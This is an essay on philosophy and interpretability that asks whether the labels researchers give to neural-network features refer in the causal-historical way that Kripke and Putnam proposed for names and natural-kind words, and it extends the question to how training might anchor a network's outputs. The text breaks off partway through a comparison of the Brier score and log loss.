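# Do the internal features of neural networks refer by causal history? Kripke, Putnam and the meaning of feature labels

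## What does it mean to say that a feature refers to something?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. They look for recurring patterns of internal activity, called features, and give each one a short description, or feature label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "positive sentiment" or "water". A label looks like an English translation of the pattern. Words stand for things, and since the 1970s many philosophers have followed Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in holding that what a word stands for depends more on its causal history than on what its users believe. To decide whether something similar holds for a pattern inside a network, we first need to know what these patterns are and what researchers assert when they label one.

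### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. For each input, every neuron computes a number, called its activation, by taking a weighted sum of numbers from earlier layers and applying a fixed function to it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the network gets better at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a picture. Engineers choose the task and the training procedure, and training produces the network's internal patterns.

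The activations of one layer, written in order, form a vector, which is a list of numbers that can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Early on, researchers studied neurons one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads in any pose. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, rather than to some subtle element the three share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons suggested that a better unit to study might be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion among the activations of several neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer has room for many more nearly independent directions than it has neurons,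 provided that only a few of them are active at once.

The most popular tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector into a long list of coefficients, one for each feature in a learned dictionary, and a decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original vector and nearly all the coefficients towards zero. In symbols, the autoencoder approximates an activation vector *h* as

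*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a direction and each *f* says how active that feature is on the present input.

An invented case with three neurons and four features shows the arithmetic. The input is a French sentence about a river.

| Feature | Direction | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0) |
| French text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
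| Cooking | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Law | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (3.0, 5.2, 1.6) |

The first neuron's activation is 3.0 here, all of it due to water. On a recipe with a cooking coefficient of 5 and no mention of water, its activation would be 4.0. Someone who watched only that neuron would find it polysemantic, even though each topic has its own direction.

The same vector has other decompositions. A dictionary with a single feature for French texts about water, pointing along (0.48, 0.84, 0.26), would reproduce it almost exactly with one coefficient of 6.2, and would be sparser. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats these features as underdetermined, meaning that the network's activity does not single out one set of them. The reconstruction can also be poor. In a test cited by Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2024)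 replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Neurons are also still candidates for features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons can give as sparse a description as an autoencoder does. Researchers therefore have some choice about what to count as "the" water feature, even before they ask what it stands for.

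### Four claims in one label

Suppose that an autoencoder, trained on a model that takes both text and pictures, yields a feature that becomes active on passages about rain, rivers and plumbing and on photographs of lakes. A researcher looks at the inputs with the highest coefficients and writes down "water". The label could be making any of four claims:

1. **Correlation.** In the researcher's examples, the feature tends to be active when the input concerns water.
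2. **Information.** The feature's activity depends on whether the input concerns water, and the dependence is no accident of the sample.
3. **Use.** The network uses the feature in dealing with water, for instance when it answers questions about it.
4. **Reference.** The feature stands for water.

A feature for something else can easily correlate with water. If every passage about water in the sample came from a sailing magazine, for example, a feature for sailing would also get the label "water".

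The information claim rules out that sort of accident. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the most permissive sense it describes, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not spurious. Mutual information is a common measure of this dependence. It is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all inputs are about water and the feature is active on exactly that half, it carries one bit about the topic. If it is active on 90% of the water inputs and 10% of the others, it carries about 0.53 bits.

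Although the number is exact, we can learn little from it about what the feature stands for. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the topic carries just as much information about the feature. If carrying information were enough for representation, Baker and colleagues point out, a person's heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. The water feature will also carry information about wetness, thirst, boats and the letters w-a-t-e-r. In a model that processes only text, the measured dependence is on the topic of a passage, and the feature is connected to the liquid itself only through the people who wrote the passage. The philosopher Fred Dretske had a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something meant carrying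 information in this sense, no state could misrepresent anything.

A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person judging which way a cloud of moving dots is drifting. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the motion of single dots, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the judgment. Neuroscientists credit one visual area, MT, with representing motion partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's decisions. The corresponding test for the water feature is to force its coefficient to zero, or to a high value, and see whether the network's handling of water changes as expected. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, build this requirement into their definition of a feature for a given concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts the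 concept and is causally relevant to it. Meeting both conditions does not settle whether the feature refers.

Apparent errors show most clearly what reference adds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) is named after a feature labeled "coffee" that also activated on coffins. The feature could stand for coffee and activate on coffins by mistake. It could equally stand for something coffee and coffins share, perhaps the letters "coff", in which case the feature is working correctly and the label is wrong. The activations are the same either way. Baker and colleagues discuss a parallel case in the brain, supposing that a region that responds to faces responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information the region carries, it represents "face or face-like object" and never errs. Its response to an outlet is an error only if we assume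 that the region's task is to pick out people.

The same difficulty could arise if the water feature became active on a description of vodka in a glass. The activation would be an error if the feature refers to water, but if it refers to clear drinkable liquids, the activation would be correct and the researcher should change the label.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes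 the stronger claim that any pattern meeting all three counts as a representation. But the criteria test one proposed property at a time, so they may not settle which property a feature's label should name. If nearly every clear drink in the training data was water, both "water" and "clear drinkable liquid" might pass.

The word "water" refers to water, but it is neither true nor false by itself; only something like "there is water here" can be false. Similarly, a feature that merely refers to water would make no mistake by becoming active on a sentence that denies the Moon has any. Its activity on the vodka passage is a mistake only if it amounts to something closer to a statement, such as "this passage concerns water". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to concepts and others to whole propositions,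 but a one-word label does not show which kind a feature is.

### Vehicle and content

Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of the word "feature". Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams showed that two of the founding papers of interpretability use "feature" for both. Olah and colleagues write that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are parts of the network. But they also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on superposition, mostly use "feature" for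 properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at times they also use it for directions in activation space.

Researchers still use "feature" for both content and vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for content, defining a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features. These are all vehicles that an experimenter can change directly. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary because "feature" has so many meanings.

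The distinction is essential to questions of reference because an internal pattern might refer to something, while water itself does not. If "feature" covers both, someone who says that a network "has a water feature" can move from an observation about activations to a conclusion about what they mean without arguing for it. If the word is reserved for the internal pattern, or vehicle, the label is a hypothesis about the vehicle's content, and we can ask what would make it true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between two research questions, what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing. It adds that answering the first requires a theory of how particular contents come to belong to particular vehicles. Some vehicles may turn out to have no content, and Chalmers recommends "feature" as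 the neutral term because it can include units that represent nothing.

A representation can also have content without belonging to a system that understands anything, as the blue line on the map does. Harding restricts the three criteria to what philosophers call subpersonal representation, in which a component of a system represents something, and makes no claim about the system as a whole. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) defends representations in brains and in artificial networks at the same level. A feature could therefore refer to water in a network that has no understanding of water and no experience of any kind, so a theory of reference for features does not have to settle whether networks have either.

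### The question

What facts, inside or outside the network, would make the feature refer to water rather than to something else or nothing?

This differs from asking how a researcher could find out, though better experiments do help. Poldrack describes how neuroscientists narrow down what a brain region responds to. A picture of a landscape on a screen activates the primary visual cortex, so the region might detect scenes, edges or images on computer screens. Neuroscientists can eliminate candidates by varying the stimulus piece by piece. In the same way, a researcher could test the water feature on vodka, on steam and on the word "water" in a crossword. These tests establish when the feature is active, but not which of those activations are mistakes, and the labels "water" and "clear drinkable liquid" differ in which activations would be mistakes.

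Metasemantics is the theory of what gives a representation its content. For a water feature, the facts that might do this fall roughly into two groups. Those inside the network are the feature's effects on later layers and on the output, and its relations to other features, such as those for ice, rivers and thirst. Those outside are the texts and pictures that shaped the feature in training, the lakes and taps that the writers and photographers had in front of them, and the task for which the engineers trained the network. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on outside facts. If it is right, a complete record of a network's weights and activations could fail to determine what its features refer to.

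The best-known arguments for externalism concern words, which have speakers who intend to use them as others do and a community that can correct mistakes. A direction in activation space has no speaker, and training can produce it without anyone intending anything by it. It still makes sense to ask what a feature refers to, because cognitive scientists routinely ascribe content to brain states, which also lack speakers. Whether the account for words also applies to features depends on which parts of it rely on speakers and their intentions.

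## How do Kripke and Putnam say that words get their referents?

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in January 1970, Kripke argued that philosophers were wrong about how a name comes to stand for someone. Putnam independently reached a similar view of words for substances and species, which he stated most fully in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Their cases all concern words and the people who use them.

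### Descriptivism

Kripke argued against descriptivism, the view that a term refers to whatever fits the descriptions its users associate with it. He traced the view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who treated an ordinary name as a disguised description. On this view, if someone associates "Napoleon" with "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", the name refers to whoever fits that description.

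Kripke thought the case for this view was powerful. The view explains how we can refer to people we cannot point to because they died long ago. It also explains how astronomers could discover that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are the same body, the planet Venus.

One difficulty is that people know different things about the same person. Frege himself noticed that one speaker may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as the man from Stagira who taught Alexander the Great. John Searle answered in 1958 that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions. Kripke restated this as a vote among the speaker's beliefs, with the more important ones counting for more. On this version, the referent is the one person who fits most of those beliefs, and if there is no single winner, the name refers to nobody. Kripke added that the descriptions must not presuppose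 the reference they are supposed to explain, so "the man I call Socrates" can't explain whom a speaker calls Socrates.

Descriptions might give the meaning of a name, or they might only settle whom it refers to. Kripke argued against the idea that they give the meaning by pointing out that Aristotle might never have gone into teaching. When we imagine that, we are still imagining something about Aristotle, even though he no longer fits a description of him as a teacher. Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it keeps the same referent when we talk about any possible situation. His remaining arguments are about whether descriptions settle the referent.

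### Ignorance and error

Kripke observed that most people who have heard of Richard Feynman can say only that he was a physicist or something of the kind. Nothing they believe distinguishes him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, yet they refer to Feynman when they say "Feynman". Other people do have a description that fits only one person, but it is circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and when asked what that theory is, they say it is Einstein's.

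Speakers can also be wrong about the person they name. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. In that case, if descriptivism were right, these people would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke concluded that they would be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

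The case of Giuseppe Peano is close to fact, which matters because a reader may distrust verdicts about invented cases. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that everyone ignored. People who learn this conclude that they were wrong about Peano, not that "Peano" was a name for Dedekind all along. They could have been wrong about Peano only if they were referring to him. The feature labeled "coffee" that also activated on coffins posed the same choice between a mistake and a different referent. With a name, however, the speaker can learn the facts and take the statement back.

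Descriptivists can try a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke objected that people can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. Peter Strawson had suggested that one speaker may borrow a reference from another, so that "Gödel" means "the man Jones calls Gödel". But speakers forget or misremember their sources. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers learning it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's description would pick out the spy. Kripke held that the speaker refers to the orator, because the name came from Smith.

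Robert Nozick suggested that some form of descriptivism might survive any objection. If anyone ever completes a theory of reference, a name's referent will be the one thing that meets the theory's conditions, and "the thing that meets those conditions" is a description. Kripke doubted that such a theory existed, and replied that the description would in any case be quite unlike the ones Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind. If the description mentions the name's history, then that history determines the referent, whether or not the speaker could state it.

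### Baptism, chain and intention

Kripke's picture starts with a baptism, in which someone first gives a thing its name. Parents name a baby, or an astronomer points at a star and names it. A baptism can also use a description. In Kripke's account, the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. The description fixed the name's referent but didn't become its meaning, because Leverrier could well have believed that Neptune might have been knocked off course a million years earlier and caused no irregularities.

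After the baptism, the parents use the name with their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone who overheard "Feynman" in a market refers to Feynman when they use the name because a chain of speakers leads back to him, even if they have forgotten who they heard it from.

For each link in the chain to preserve reference, the person who learns a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Kripke imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding that it would suit his pet aardvark. A causal chain would run from the emperor to the aardvark's name, and on to everyone who later learned it from Kripke. But none of them would be using it to refer to the emperor, because Kripke did not intend to keep the reference and had, in effect, held a new baptism.

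Kripke didn't think he had found sufficient conditions for reference. There may be a causal chain from our use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to him. In another of his cases, a teacher tells a class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher used the first name that came to mind, "George Smith", which happens to be a neighbour's. Kripke was not sure that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. Later critics added cases such as Gareth Evans's "Madagascar", a name that changed its referent although its users meant to keep it. Michael Devitt responded that later encounters with a thing can ground a name again.

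For these reasons Kripke called his proposal "a better picture" and denied that it was a theory. He also acknowledged that it takes for granted the notion of intending to use the same reference. It explains how reference passes from one speaker to another who can already have such intentions. To explain how an internal state first comes to stand for something, we need an account that does not assume these intentions.

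### From people to substances

In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that words such as "gold", "tiger" and "water" behave much more like names than philosophers had supposed. He imagined us discovering that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because of an optical illusion common near gold mines. Newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold to the untrained eye but is a different substance. Gold's familiar appearance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being gold.

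Kripke imagined a baptism for a word like "gold". Someone points to a pile of items and declares that gold is the substance found in all, or almost all, of them. "Almost all" allows for a few lumps of pyrites in the pile, which turn out not to be gold. The ceremony is a model of how the word works, and Kripke admitted that it was hypothetical and somewhat artificial.

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, had already linked words for natural kinds to a nature that the members of a kind share. He thought it was the job of science to discover that nature, such as chromosome structure for lemons and being a proton donor for acids.

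### Twin Earth

Putnam argued in *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and at greater length two years later, that two assumptions about meaning cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state that presupposes nothing outside the person. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state use a word with the same extension, and Putnam described two people for whom this is false.

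1. Somewhere there is a planet very like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and in its rain has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish XYZ from water, and it quenches thirst just as well.
2. A spaceship from Earth arrives. The crew at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. When they discover what the local liquid is, they report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth would report that on Earth it means H2O.
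3. Now go back to 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about what each calls "water", the same feelings and the same interior monologue.
4. Oscar₁'s word applied to H2O in 1750, as the English word did in 1950. Oscar₂'s word applied to XYZ. The two men were in the same psychological state and their words had different extensions.

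A critic could accept the story up to 1750 and reject the last step. Perhaps "water" then covered any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and chemists narrowed it later. Putnam's answer begins with someone who teaches the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is water". The teacher assumes that what is in the glass is the same liquid as most of what other speakers have called water. If the glass happens to contain gin, the assumption is false and the teacher does not want the lesson to count. If it is true, then

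*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as *this*.

The formula has two readings when we apply it to other possible situations. "This" could pick out whatever fills the glass in the situation under discussion, so water would be XYZ in any world where XYZ filled the glass. Or it could always pick out what fills the glass in the actual world. Putnam held that speakers intend the second reading, which makes "water" a rigid designator in Kripke's sense. He also compared the word to "I" and "here". Water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here, so the two Oscars, who are in different places, use the word to refer to different liquids.

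This is how a word can refer to H2O before anyone knows any chemistry. Two samples count as the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. Finding out whether they agree may take any amount of research, but whether they do doesn't depend on that research. Similarly, someone who says "everyone with the same blood type as this man" picks out a definite group of people, even if nobody has tested any blood. A speaker in 1750 could indicate a sample and intend "water" to cover whatever was the same liquid, and the sample's composition determined what else the word covered. If someone had brought that speaker a bottle of XYZ, calling it water would have been a mistake, although nobody alive could have detected it.

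Putnam held that a speaker can misapply a word even when nobody at the time could detect the mistake. He considered a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but would fail modern ones, and said that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. To the objection "who's to say?" he answered that we are, using the best theory now available. He argued that anyone who rejects this answer should stop talking about what Archimedes' word was true of. He also gave a less sweeping reply. The metal would have behaved differently from real gold in some experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted, and if Archimedes had seen this, he might have come to doubt that it was gold. This seems the better reply because it relies on how Archimedes himself used the word. It is also a claim about actual speakers that could be false, and Putnam admitted that nobody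 can be certain that ancient Greek words for kinds worked as modern English ones do.

### What the samples must share

The same-liquid relation can extend a word from a few samples to every other instance only if the samples have something in common besides their appearance, and sometimes they don't. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have similar textures but different compositions. Putnam said that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, "water" would have been like "jade", and there would have been two kinds of water. If the samples had been a mixture of many liquids with only their appearance in common, anything with enough of that appearance would have been water. Kripke likewise thought that if a supposed sample of gold turned out to be badly mixed, speakers might recognise two kinds of gold or drop the word. When the samples belong to no real kind,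 reference works much as descriptivism says it does.

Kripke and Putnam did not claim that every word refers by way of a hidden nature. Kripke allowed that "foolish", "fat" and "yellow" may just express properties. Putnam applied his account more widely, even to "pencil", but he exempted words like "hunter", which simply means one who hunts. The labels that researchers give to features vary in the same way. "Water" names a substance and "Golden Gate Bridge" names a particular thing, but it is hard to say what hidden nature all cases of positive sentiment would share. Extending the account from words to features needs its own argument, and even then it may fit only some features.

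### Stereotypes, experts and other speakers

Putnam held that the surroundings settle a word's extension, but that a speaker still has to know the stereotype, a conventional idea of what a normal member of the kind is like. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger". English speakers have to know that tigers are supposed to have stripes, although an albino tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Putnam proposed to describe a word's meaning by listing several components, including its stereotype.

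| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical category | Mass noun, concrete | The same |
| General category | Natural kind, liquid | The same |
| Stereotype | Colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | The same |
| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities | XYZ |

Every row except the last describes what an individual speaker knows. On this proposal, the Oscars are equally competent speakers whose words differ in meaning.

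Sometimes a speaker's stereotype is too thin to identify the kind. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People who buy and wear gold rely in the same way on the few who can test it. Putnam wrote that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like a hammer, which one person can use, and too little as tools like a steamship, which takes a crew. The division of labour cannot explain why the two Oscars refer to different things, though, since neither planet had any experts on water in 1750. Their words differ in reference because the liquids on their planets differ.

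Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* describes a case in which whether a man is right depends on how other people use a word. A patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, because his community applies the word only to ailments of the joints. Burge then supposed that the same man, with the same body, the same pains and the same words running through his head, had grown up in a community where "arthritis" also covered ailments like the one in his thigh. There he would be right. A review of Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes him in that community as thinking about "tharthritis" instead of arthritis. Unlike the Twin Earth case, which changes the liquid people talk about, Burge's case changes only how other people talk.

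Putnam was writing about the extension of words, while Burge's conclusion was about what the patient thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* treats these as separate theses, and many of the thought experiments about minds were inspired by the earlier ones about words. Philosophers have therefore already extended arguments about words to people's inner states. But Burge's patient speaks his community's language and will presumably accept the doctor's correction. A feature does neither, so the patient's case does not show that a feature's content depends on how anyone else uses a word.

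### Doubts about the verdict

Almost none of the water people encounter is pure H2O. Seawater is about 3.5% salt by weight and still counts as water, while black tea, which contains much less dissolved material, does not. Being mostly H2O is therefore not enough to make something water in the ordinary sense. Putnam recognized the problem of impurities, and joked that the liquid in Lake Michigan was only dubiously water in 1950. He replied that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their *important* properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. In one context "water" means the chemically pure substance, and in another it means what is in the lake. He even allowed that someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water.

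The reply preserves the main verdict, because XYZ is a different substance, not H2O with something added. But it also means that Putnam lets speakers' interests help determine the extension of "water". Chemists can measure how much salt or tannin a sample contains, but chemistry doesn't determine how much is too much for the sample to count as water. If a feature's referent is to have a similarly definite boundary, something about the network or its training must help set it, as interests do for speakers' words.

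Another critic proposed that anything with enough of a lemon's visible characteristics is a lemon in the ordinary sense, and that genetic structure matters only when scientists are talking. Putnam disagreed about ordinary usage. He thought that if an electron microscope revealed that a lemon-like object was a machine, people would stop calling it a lemon in the usual sense. Speakers don't need to know anything about genes for this to be true, as long as they use the word for whatever has the same nature as normal lemons.

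Another problem is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ cannot be physical duplicates. Putnam needed them to match only in their psychological states. A defender of the old assumptions might still look for a relevant difference inside their bodies, but could not do so in Putnam's other examples. In one, people on Twin Earth make their pots from molybdenum and call it "aluminum". In another, they have switched the words "elm" and "beech". Two speakers in these cases could be identical molecule for molecule, and their words would still apply to different things.

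David Lewis agreed that "water" has different extensions on the two planets, but proposed that it has the same meaning on both. On his view, the meaning is like a rule that gives an extension for each speaker and setting. The word "I" works this way, since it means the same for everyone but refers to whoever is speaking. Putnam objected that "elm" and "beech" would then have the same meaning for someone who can't tell the trees apart. Lewis and Putnam disagree about what to call "meaning", but both hold that what a word applies to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, which is all that a theory of reference needs here.

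Accounts differ on how widely philosophers accept such views. One philosopher quoted in the New Statesman says that "we're all externalists now". Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, finds no consensus and cites a 2009 survey in which only a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists. The survey was about the contents of minds, which are closer to neural network features than words are.

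### The ingredients

An account of this type has five elements, which work somewhat differently for a person's name than for a substance word. For most of these elements, Kripke and Putnam give examples of what happens when the element is missing.

| Ingredient | "Gödel" | "Water" | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample: what serves as the standard | The baby his parents named | The liquid in local lakes and glasses | A description can replace it, as with Neptune |
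| Contact: a causal link to the sample | The parents see and hold him | People drink the liquid and point to it | The link can be indirect, as when Neptune disturbed other orbits |
| Intention: what the speaker means to do with the word | To refer to the same man as before | To cover whatever is the same liquid | The name passes to an aardvark |
| Chain: the route from the first use to the present one | Speakers who passed on the name | Generations of English speakers | The same sound can be a different name |
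| Real kind: what the samples share | Not needed for one individual | H2O | There are two kinds, as with jade, or appearance decides |

Three of these do not require a speaker. Rainwater makes contact with a roof, and the drops belong to one kind of liquid, whether or not anyone names it. Intention does require a speaker, and so does the chain as Kripke describes it, because each new speaker must intend to keep the reference. Intention also helps to choose the sample. A person who points at a glass of water is pointing at a liquid, a drink and something cold, and this ambiguity gives rise to what philosophers call the qua problem. Putnam's teacher avoids it by saying "this *liquid*" and meaning it. Training gives a network many examples, but nobody points at one of them to fix what a particular feature refers to. If the feature refers for the reasons that "water" does, some part of the training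 process has to pick out the relevant kind, as the teacher's intention did.

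## Does training a network do the work of a naming ceremony?

Putnam's teacher singled out a kind by meaning "this *liquid*", and Kripke's parents singled out a baby by deciding to name him. A neural network makes no such decision during training, but Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that training can still tie its outputs to a property, much as a baptism ties a name to its bearer. Their example is SmartCredit, an invented network that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. It processes the record of an applicant called Lucie and prints "high risk". What makes this output about the danger that Lucie won't repay?

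People read SmartCredit's output and act on it. Cappelen and Dever postpone discussing the states inside the network, so even if their account works for the printed verdicts, extending it to features requires a further argument.

### From baptism to anchoring

Cappelen and Dever point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that Lucie is high risk. An engineer could make SmartCredit print "duck" in the same cases without changing the calculation that leads to the output.

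Externalists look for the answer in the network's history, but Kripke's account does not fit that history as it stands. Nobody holds a baptism for SmartCredit. The network cannot point at a risky borrower, and it has no intention of using "high risk" as earlier speakers did. Cappelen and Dever respond by abstracting from the human case. They treat baptism as the human way of doing a more general job, remove the details that apply only to people, and ask what else could do that job. For SmartCredit their answer is training, which goes roughly as follows:

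1. Engineers collect the records of past borrowers and label each one "high risk" or "low risk".
2. The network computes an output for each record. An algorithm measures how far the output is from the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
3. After many rounds, the network mostly gives the output "high risk" to records like those that had that label.
4. The borrowers with that label were high risk, so their being high risk helped to shape the network. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, training has anchored the output to that property.

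The labelled borrowers serve as the sample, and their records provide the causal contact. Comparison with the labels partly replaces the teacher's intention in narrowing down which property is meant. Borrowers with either label are all adults and customers of the bank, so training cannot reduce the error by making the network respond to those properties. Someone who points at a single glass of water offers no such contrast between examples. The labels still leave many candidates, though, because they cannot distinguish high risk from any property that always accompanied it in the training set.

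Cappelen and Dever explain how SmartCredit's outputs could have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. In a review of their book, Mahant says its essential premise is that such outputs seem to have those contents. Cappelen and Dever are not trying to convince someone who thinks the outputs have no content at all.

### Which property?

Training sets are rarely as tidy as step 4 assumes. Cappelen and Dever discuss several complications as choice points, where theories of anchoring could differ.

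Suppose that three of the borrowers labelled "high risk" were in fact perfectly safe. One option is to say that the output is anchored to high risk and that the three labels are errors. The other is to look for a property that all the labelled borrowers share, including those three, which might be something as odd as "high risk or one of these three people". Kripke's baptism of gold allowed for a few stray samples with the words "almost all". SmartCredit's engineers make no such allowance, and the training algorithm treats the three wrong labels exactly like the rest. It seems reasonable to discount them anyway. If we don't, a network that has memorised the three cases and still prints "high risk" for those borrowers makes no mistake. (How many wrong labels an anchor could survive is a separate matter.)

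The second complication is that engineers might invent the training cases. If no risky borrower ever contributed a record, high risk seems to have had no part in causing the network to be as it is. Leverrier's naming of Neptune suggests a reply. He used a description to pick out the planet, and engineers who make up a record with low income and many missed payments also rely on a description, of a risky borrower. But then the description fixes the reference, rather than causal contact. An externalist could insist that the engineers' idea of risk came from real borrowers, in which case those borrowers affected the network through the engineers' minds.

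The most important choice is whether the labellers' intentions help determine what the output is anchored to. Suppose the bank's staff meant to mark the borrowers who were likely to default, but instead marked everyone from two neighbourhoods, where defaults were no more common than elsewhere. On what I will call the *common-property view*, the output is anchored to the property the marked borrowers shared, which is living in one of those neighbourhoods. On the *intended-property view*, it is anchored to the property the staff meant to mark. If Lucie lives in one of the neighbourhoods and always repays her debts, "high risk" is true of her on the common-property view and false on the intended-property view.

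The intended-property view gives the more natural verdict, because Lucie has grounds for complaint against the bank only if the output is wrong about her. Putnam's teacher is a partial precedent, since the teacher would not want a lesson in the word "water" to count if the glass held gin. But this view requires labellers with intentions, so it still relies on intention, now that of the people who prepared the training data rather than the speaker's.

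### Does the measure of error matter?

Engineers must also choose how to measure the distance between an output and a label. Cappelen and Dever compare two common measures, the Brier score and log loss. If the measure helps determine the anchor, "high risk" could mean different things in two networks trained on the same labelled borrowers.

Suppose that SmartCredit gives a probability *p* that a borrower is high risk, and let *y* be 1 if the borrower is high risk and 0 if not. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for the two classes:

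Brier = (*p* − *y*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *y*))² = 2(*p* − *y*)²

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. Lower is better on both measures. The two measures compare as follows for a borrower who really is high risk.

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.960 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 6.91 |

Moving from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier score by about 2% and the log loss by 50%, so log loss punishes a confident mistake much more heavily. (The formula that Cappelen and Dever display covers only one class and would give half these Brier scores, but their figures use both classes. Halving every score does not change which network does better.)

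This contrast makes the two measures look more different than they are. Take all the borrowers with a certain record, and let *q* be the proportion of them who are high risk. If the network gives each of them the probability *p*, its average scores are

average Brier = 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]

average log loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

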